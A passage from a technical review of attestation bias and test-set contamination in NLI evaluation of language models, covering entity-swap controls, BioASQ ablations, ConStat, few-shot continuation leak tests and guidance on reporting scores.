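GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so the error was 2.2 times as likely when the model had classified the hypothesis as true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Neither of these two models had instruction tuning, so the bias must arise at least partly in pre-training.

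The control is imperfect: McKenna and colleagues inspected the new items and found that 9.6% were real entailments. That is far too few to account for GPT-3.5's 41.3%.

### The entity-swap control

The second control keeps the inference and removes the familiar fact:

1. Find the names in an item and the type of each, such as "location" or "food".
2. Replace each name with another of the same type, in both the premise and the hypothesis. As a further check, make a version with placeholders such as "location X".
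3. Keep the original label.
4. Compare the model's recall, the share of true entailments that it recognises, on the original and altered items.

"India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if we replace "India" with "Helsinki" and "rice" with "Granny Smith apples". McKenna and colleagues tested models once with names that are rare in news text and once with common names. The table gives recall in per cent.

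| Version | LLaMA, Levy/Holt | GPT-3.5, Levy/Holt | PaLM, Levy/Holt | LLaMA, RTE-1 | GPT-3.5, RTE-1 | PaLM, RTE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 52.5 | 96.5 | 84.0 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 91.3 | 71.5 |
| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

Substituting common names lowered GPT-3.5's recall on Levy/Holt by 37 points. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as an index to remembered statements, and that having read a lot about something makes it harder for them to draw new inferences about it. The oddness of the new sentences could explain some of the drop, but the versions with rare names are just as odd and lowered recall less. On RTE-1, the effect was much smaller for PaLM, and LLaMA's recall rose with rare names.

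GPT-3.5's accuracy fell less than its recall with common names, because its precision, the share of its "entailment" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half of the items are entailments, its accuracy works out at about 68% with the original names and 65% with common ones. LLaMA's accuracy fell by about 4 points and PaLM's by 8. With the original names, GPT-3.5 had answered "entailment" to about three-quarters of the items, including many where only the reverse entailment holds. One would expect this from a model that knows both that Google owns YouTube and that Google bought it.

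### Scores when belief opposes the label

McKenna and colleagues also scored the consistent and adversarial items separately, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). This measures how well a model's confidence separates entailments from the rest at every possible cut-off. They rescaled it so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. If *p* is the share of entailments, then

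normalised AUC = 100 × (AUC − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

| Model | Levy/Holt, consistent | Levy/Holt, adversarial | RTE-1, consistent | RTE-1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On the adversarial Levy/Holt items, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. PaLM, the strongest of the three, lost less than four points on RTE-1, so longer and more varied items do not necessarily produce a large gap.

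GPT-3.5's gap depends on how one divides the items. When McKenna and colleagues used a majority vote of the three models to decide which hypotheses were attested, GPT-3.5 scored 70.8 and 23.5, a gap of 47 points instead of 74. The gaps for LLaMA and PaLM hardly changed.

They also ran a small test of GPT-4 with no solved examples, using the same majority vote. It beat a random baseline by 14.8 points on the consistent items and 5.6 points on the adversarial items. These margins are in F1, which combines precision and recall, so they are not comparable with the figures in the table.

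### Evidence from later models

The bias persisted in later models. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored near zero on adversarial items. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-premise test on Llama 3, Mistral and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and found the same bias.

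The more recent evidence comes from related tasks. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, things with engines need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Twelve models did better when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted, and the average difference was 10.8 points. It was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for a weak one. These differences do not measure the effect of belief alone, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable.

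*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information contradicts it, and found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed the bias.

The competition series SemEval made the problem a shared task in 2026. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers used 960 syllogisms and scored each system by

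accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where the content effect measures how far believability sways the system's judgements. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, while a content effect of 1 costs it about 41% of its score.

These results suggest that strong current models, especially those that reason before answering, are much less prone to the bias than GPT-3.5 was, but they do not establish this for NLI datasets.

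### Why SNLI should be less exposed than RTE

RTE's hypotheses are often about people and companies in the news, so a model may well have read the relevant facts, such as the name of Nicolas Cage's son. An SNLI hypothesis like "The man is sleeping" is about an unnamed man in a single photo, and a model could not have learned from the web whether he is asleep. Attestation bias should therefore affect SNLI scores much less than RTE scores.

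This is an inference, though McKenna and colleagues' data offer some support. They replaced the names in the Levy/Holt random-premise items with placeholders, which left the models few remembered facts to use. GPT-3.5 then labelled only two of the hypotheses true, while LLaMA did so for 6.2% and PaLM for 3.9%.

Cheng, Li and colleagues also provide a partial test on SNLI itself. They note that SNLI items typically have no named entities, yet swapping the nouns lowered the models' AUC by about 7 to 10 points. The models evidently depend on the particular nouns, but perhaps not because of remembered facts. The inference in SNLI often depends on the nouns, as when "dogs" entails "animals", so a swap can make an item harder or stranger as well as unfamiliar.

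Some SNLI hypotheses, such as "There are animals outdoors", are also true in general, so a model could call them attested. The syllogism results show that plausible claims about cars or whales can sway models even though they contain no names. Pairing SNLI hypotheses with random premises, and splitting the results by whether the model calls each hypothesis true, would measure how much this affects the model's answers. The new pairs would need to be checked by hand, since a randomly chosen SNLI caption often still bears on the hypothesis.

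### BioASQ without its evidence

Results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages from research papers, show how well models can answer from remembered facts. In their November 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept its 1,519 yes/no questions intact but removed the passages. The table gives the percentage of above-chance AUC that each model retained, next to its result on MNLI without the premise.

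| Model | MNLI, no premise | BioASQ, no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26 | 83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 51 | 77 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 41 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 88 |

They used AUC instead of accuracy because most of the models increasingly answered "yes" as the evidence got worse.

Cues like those in MNLI's hypotheses do not seem to explain these results. A classifier that used only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% obtained by always giving the more common answer.

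Leakage of BioASQ is also an unlikely explanation, though the evidence is less direct. BioASQ had too few recent yes/no questions to compare with older ones, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used its factoid questions, which ask for a specific name or fact. When given no evidence, the models kept about as much of their performance on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. Whether the passages had appeared in the OLMo 2 corpus also made no measurable difference. The models most likely already knew the relevant medical facts.

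Giving GPT-4o the passages raised its AUC by only about five points. A high BioASQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model read the passages, even if the benchmark never leaked. The same would be true of an NLI dataset built from well-known facts, but much less so of one built from captions of strangers' photos.

### Remedies

McKenna and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling GPT-3.5 to treat the statements as hypothetical and disregard whether they were true. On random premises, its rate of wrong "entailment" answers fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the rest. The rate for attested hypotheses was still 2.2 times the rate for the others.

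Masking the names works better. When placeholders replaced them, GPT-3.5's gap between consistent and adversarial Levy/Holt items shrank from 74 points to 48, and LLaMA's from 57 to 18. But masking strengthens another shortcut, frequency bias, the tendency to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. With random premises and masked names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis used the more common expression. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) takes masking further by reducing a syllogism to its abstract structure, which substantially lowered the content effect. This suits syllogisms, but many SNLI items depend on what the words mean.

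Liu and colleagues instead use the bias. Their method has a language model rewrite the premise as several true statements, asks the entailment question for each and combines the answers. To judge whether owning entails buying, for example, one could ask about several real owners and their companies. If some of them founded the company, the hypothesis that they bought it is false, and a model answering from memory will tend to reject the entailment correctly. The method also amplifies frequency bias.

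Other remedies retrain the model, so they can improve future systems but cannot correct an existing model's score. Cheng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on valid inferences about invented facts, which the models could not answer from memory. This reduced errors caused by attestation bias and raised scores on both the original datasets and versions with swapped names.

A follow-up, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025), suggests that part of the improvement came from another shortcut, word frequency. It compared four models before and after this kind of training. On Levy/Holt items where word frequency points to the right answer, AUC rose by between 1 and 18 points. On items where it points to the wrong answer, AUC changed by between −3 and +2 points. Frequency is a partly reliable guide, because a specific verb such as "whisper"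 entails a general one such as "talk", and general verbs are usually more common, but a model that relies on it will fail on the exceptions.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a fact-checking model on each claim twice. The correct output is the verdict and its supporting sentences when the model has the full evidence, and "not enough information" when those sentences are removed. Models trained this way relied more on the evidence than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires finding every supporting sentence, because the original verdict would still be correct if one remained. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models search for sentences that the human annotators had missed.

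The same idea would be easy to apply to SNLI, because removing the premise leaves no other evidence for the hypothesis. An older NLI classifier could also check a language model's doubtful "entailment" answers. *InteGround* (2025) found that language models tended to fill gaps in incomplete evidence from memory, while classifiers trained for NLI were more conservative. Combining the two reduced unsupported "entailment" answers but also somewhat lowered overall performance. On SNLI, however, such a classifier would reintroduce the dataset cues it learned from the training split.

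## Comparing model families and reporting a score

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, and a leak does the most harm when only one of the models was exposed to it. Suppose that without leakage model A would score 86% on SNLI and model B would score 88%, but that A's training data contained 20% of the test items with their labels and A reproduces all of those labels. By the inflation formula, A gains 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 points and scores 88.8%, which puts it ahead of B.

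| Who saw 20% of the items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.0 | 88.0 | B, by 2.0 |
| Only A | 88.8 | 88.0 | A, by 0.8 |
| Both | 88.8 | 90.4 | B, by 1.6 |

A has to recall the labels of about 14% of the test set to match B's score. If it had memorised only a tenth of the leaked labels, it would gain 0.28 points and still score below B.

In the last row the order is right and the gap is only slightly narrower, so nobody would notice a problem from the ranking. But the scores are still wrong. B appears to agree with SNLI's gold labels more often than a single human annotator does (89.0%), although without the leak it would agree less often than the annotator. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz and colleagues worry most about this kind of damage, in which contamination leads researchers to accept a false scientific conclusion or reject a correct one.

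### What researchers know about each family

The table covers only evidence from NLI datasets.

| Family | Can outsiders search the training data? | Tests | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Yes, though OLMo 3's data had no exact-search index in November 2026 | Searches for SNLI in Dolma, and for MNLI, RTE and ANLI in the OLMo 2 corpus | Dolma, used for the first models, contains over 90% of SNLI's test pairs. The OLMo 2 corpus almost certainly has no plain-text copy of MNLI's development set. |
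| Llama | No | Clean-subset scores for two Llama-style models trained from scratch; ChaosNLI labels for Llama 3.1 | Almost no inflation in the two experimental models. Llama 3.1 does not recite SNLI's labels wholesale. |
| Mistral | No | ChaosNLI labels for three older models; damaged and new items for Mistral Large 3 | The older models do not recite SNLI's labels wholesale. Mistral Large 3's exposure is unknown. |
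| Qwen | No | Masked words, Min-K%++, damaged and new items | No NLI dataset stands out, but these tests could easily miss a leak. |
| GPT | No | Clean-subset scores for GPT-3; item completion for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; damaged and new items for GPT-4o | No visible inflation for GPT-3 on ANLI or RTE. GPT-4 completed some WNLI items, possibly by inference. GPT-4o's exposure is unknown. |
| DeepSeek | No | Damaged and new items | Exposure unknown |
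| Grok | No | Damaged and new items, with at most 400 items per task | Exposure unknown |
| Fine-tuned multilingual encoders | Partly, since model cards describe the fine-tuning data | The AfriXNLI audit | MiniLM and mDeBERTa trained on XNLI's development items. XLM-R-large probably trained on test items too. |

The model families that look worst here are the ones whose developers disclosed the most. For BLOOM, another open model, Sainz and colleagues cite a search of the training data that found XNLI. The contamination database has the same bias. Sainz and colleagues count 24 reports in it for GPT-3 and one for Claude 3 Opus, probably because OpenAI published its own overlap analysis for GPT-3, so the counts are not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

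A table in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), compiled from three earlier papers, marks XNLI as contaminated for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B and Aya 23 8B, and as clean for older instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. XNLI may have entered the newer training sets, or the tests behind the table may flag newer models too readily, since the table marks at least six of its seven benchmarks as contaminated for each of the newer Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

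*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) compares current model families on SARA, a tax-law dataset with entailment and numerical questions. It estimates contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. When the models answered directly, Gemini scored 94.85% and GPT-4.1 scored 85.66%. Newer models tended to have higher contamination estimates, but they are also usually more capable, so the gap in scores cannot be attributed to exposure. When the models instead translated cases into Prolog, a logic programming language, Gemini's entailment accuracy was 86.80%, close to the 83.80% of the less contaminated Claude Sonnet 4. Because writing Prolog is a separate skill, Gemini's eight-point drop does not measure how much contamination inflated its direct score.

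### Other reasons why families differ

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report scores for undamaged items that differ widely between model families. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 98.2 |
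| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 99.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 98.8 |

OLMo 3 7B beats GPT-4o by seven points on MNLI and loses to it by 20 on ANLI. The presence of MNLI in OLMo's training data could produce a gap of this size, but so could several other things.

One is answer bias. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 63% of the intact MNLI items. Its accuracy after centring, which removes that preference, is about 82%, calculated from the published figures. The bias therefore lowers its accuracy by about 15 points, more than a model with a clean accuracy of 90% could gain by memorising the whole test. The new-item scores are centred wherever the model provides answer scores, which explains part of the difference between the columns.

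The prompt also affects scores. Unlike the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 32B did well on MNLI without any solved examples, perhaps because it had to answer with a word instead of a letter. Five examples did not improve its MNLI score but added one to four points on each round of ANLI. A few-shot score for one model family is therefore not comparable with a zero-shot score for another.

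Grok, the only model in the table that reasons before answering, ranks first on ANLI and second to last on MNLI, though on a small sample. Reasoning may help with ANLI's harder inferences and do little for MNLI, where many of the remaining errors are disputable. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B's predictions differed from the gold label, and found all of them at least somewhat open to interpretation. A model that has learned the MNLI annotators' preferences, perhaps from the training split, would score higher on such items without recalling any of them. The model families score nearly the same on the new items, which exclude most disputable cases.

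Content filters are a smaller complication with hosted models. Providers' filters blocked up to 0.5% of the MNLI and ANLI items in a condition, and the study counted these as errors. This could lower a score by up to half a point, which is more than half of A's lead over B.

### Comparing a model with its peers

A score on new items is hard to interpret alone, because the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to correct for this:

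1. Score a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a similar second benchmark.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its score on the second benchmark. Roughly, a model in the middle of the group on one should be in the middle on the other.
3. Use the curve to predict the original score of the model under suspicion, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
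4. Repeat the calculation with resampled models and items to get a p-value.

If *S* is the suspected model's score and *H* is the fitted curve, the estimate is

*δ* = *S*(original) − *H*(*S*(second benchmark)).

In their illustration, a model's score of 60% on the second benchmark predicts a score of 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so *δ* is 35 points.

The second benchmark determines what the test can detect. If it rewords the original items, a large *δ* suggests that the model memorised their wording. If it contains new items of the same kind, a large *δ* suggests that the model learned the original items and cannot do as well on others. Using a different benchmark for the same task gives the broadest but least reliable test. Phi-2, for example, had a *δ* of 36 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues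 think this was mainly because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must answer immediately on MathQA.

ConStat was validated on models deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning on benchmark items. With new items as the second benchmark, it detected 98% of these models, and its estimates closely followed the true effects (*r*² = 0.94). Among released models, it found that scores were inflated by 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on a set of science questions and by 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. Of the Qwen 1.5 models, only the 4-billion-parameter version showed this kind of inflation, with 5.4 points on GSM8K.

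None of the tests used SNLI or MNLI. The closest was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. The estimate for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag was 3.1 points.

ConStat would suit SNLI because Stanford's instructions to the crowdworkers are public, so researchers could follow them to write new items. A model trained only on SNLI's training split would probably do as well on those items as on the test set, so ConStat would correctly not flag it for memorising the test set. If MNLI were the comparison instead, the same model's SNLI score might look inflated. ConStat also cannot detect a leak that all the reference models share, as in the last row of the ranking example, because the curve would already include its effect.

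Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that two equal scores can deserve different amounts of confidence. In their test, copies of a model rewrote each question with deletions and added noise, and another copy answered from the rewrites. Ten of the 12 models scored higher with eight rewrites than with one faithful version, which they interpret as reactivated memory. Their evidence is weak because they used only 100 questions, and because several rewrites together may restore what each one lost or pass on some of the rewriters' reasoning.

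### Letting a model continue the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), from the groups Xinxu AI and GAIR, provides the most direct recent evidence of leakage. It defines benchleaking as a benchmark's test examples getting into training data. Optimising for a benchmark without its test examples, for instance by training on imitations of them, is called "benchmaxxing".

The researchers tested four base models with few-shot continuation. They gave each model several solved examples and a test question, and disabled the signals that normally end its output. A base model then continues in the same format, usually with invented questions, but some of these models wrote out real ones. After solving one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original, "examble".

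This is close to a definition that Sainz and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a test item is "extractable" if the model generates it when given the preceding items in the file. The new paper counts an item as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all match, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. It does not count items already in the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of items leaked on seven of the 20 benchmarks, followed by average scores on all 20.

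| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
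| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The Anti-Hack score marks every leaked item wrong and leaves the number of items unchanged. It moves ERNIE from first place to last.

WinoGrande's figures are not evidence of memorisation. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can write the other. The Anti-Hack score still penalises these matches, so they account for over a third of the small drops in score for DeepSeek and Hy3.

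The Anti-Hack score is also much too low to use as an estimate of a model's ability, because it counts every leaked item as wrong. In the ranking example, A's Anti-Hack score would be 68.8%, but its accuracy without the leak is 86%.

ERNIE's accuracy on the unmatched items, which can be calculated from the published figures, is a fairer score. On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE scored 59% overall, about 76% on the leaked items and 50% on the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full set, so ERNIE's lead there seems to come from the leaked items. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ERNIE scored 98.6% overall and 97% on the unmatched items. The Anti-Hack score for OpenBookQA is 14.2%. Some unmatched items may also have leaked, which would make the 50% and 97% figures too high.

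The paper also repeats two studies of AI agents. When the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks were altered, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. On command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules it had never been given in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules in 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 in 6 of 66.

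The evidence for heavy leakage in ERNIE is about as strong as it can be without access to the training data. The claim in the title is less well supported, because four base models and a few agent comparisons are not enough to establish a trend.

None of the 20 benchmarks is an NLI dataset, so the paper provides no evidence that any of these models saw SNLI. Few-shot continuation would take little compute to run on SNLI, but it would need a safeguard against matches that do not come from memorisation, a problem also seen on WinoGrande. In SNLI, the same caption appears with three hypotheses, so a model that has just read one of them could write "The man is sleeping" for the next and match a real item by chance. Counting only items whose caption is not in the prompt would help, as would comparing several models. A similar match rate in all of them, as on WinoGrande, would suggest that the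 matches result from the dataset's construction. A match rate of zero would not prove that the training data excluded SNLI.

### What a report should contain

Developers rarely publish NLI scores for large language models. Madaan and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that GPT-3's was the only release paper to include an NLI benchmark. That is slightly too strong, since the papers on FLAN and GLaM did too, and it does not cover the models of 2026. The scores for 2026 models in this section come from outside researchers, who choose their own prompts and usually cannot search the training data. Their reports therefore need to include enough detail for readers to judge the score:

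| Item | What to state for SNLI |
|---|---|
| Dataset and split | The release, the split and the number of labelled items (9,824 for test, 9,842 for development) |
| Method | The prompt, the number of solved examples, how the answer was scored, whether the model reasoned first, and the date of the test |
| Known exposure | Whether the test items, the training split or e-SNLI are in the training data, with "unknown" kept separate from "searched and not found" |
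| Overlap rule | The fields searched, the length of match, the threshold, and whether labels had to match |
| Clean-subset score | Accuracy on the unflagged items, how many there are, and a 95% interval |
| Hypothesis-only baseline | The accuracy of a classifier that never sees the premise (67% to 72% in published work) |
| Fresh items | Accuracy on new items, with the date of writing and the number of annotators |

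Reports need to state their overlap rule because developers use the same words for different calculations. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists several of these calculations. Google's PaLM team scored an item by the share of its n-grams that appeared in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 team counted matching tokens and allowed a few mismatches within a match. "20% contaminated" can therefore describe different sets of items in two reports.

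For an accuracy *b* on *N* clean items, the 95% interval is approximately

*b* ± 1.96 √( *b*(1 − *b*)/*N* ).

At 88% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.6 points for the full SNLI test set and ±2 points for 1,000 items. Two models should be compared on the same items, those flagged for neither model. In the ranking example, A would then score 86% and B 88%, which restores the correct order.

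A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If exactly one of A and B were right on 8% of the full test set, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.3 points, and A's false lead of 0.8 points would be statistically significant.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend the last two entries in the table for studies of damaged inputs, but both are equally useful for ordinary scores. Even newly written test items may end up in the training data of later models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis plan to release their 368 items on publication, and anyone who tests a hosted model has to send it the sentences. The test date therefore matters as much as the score.
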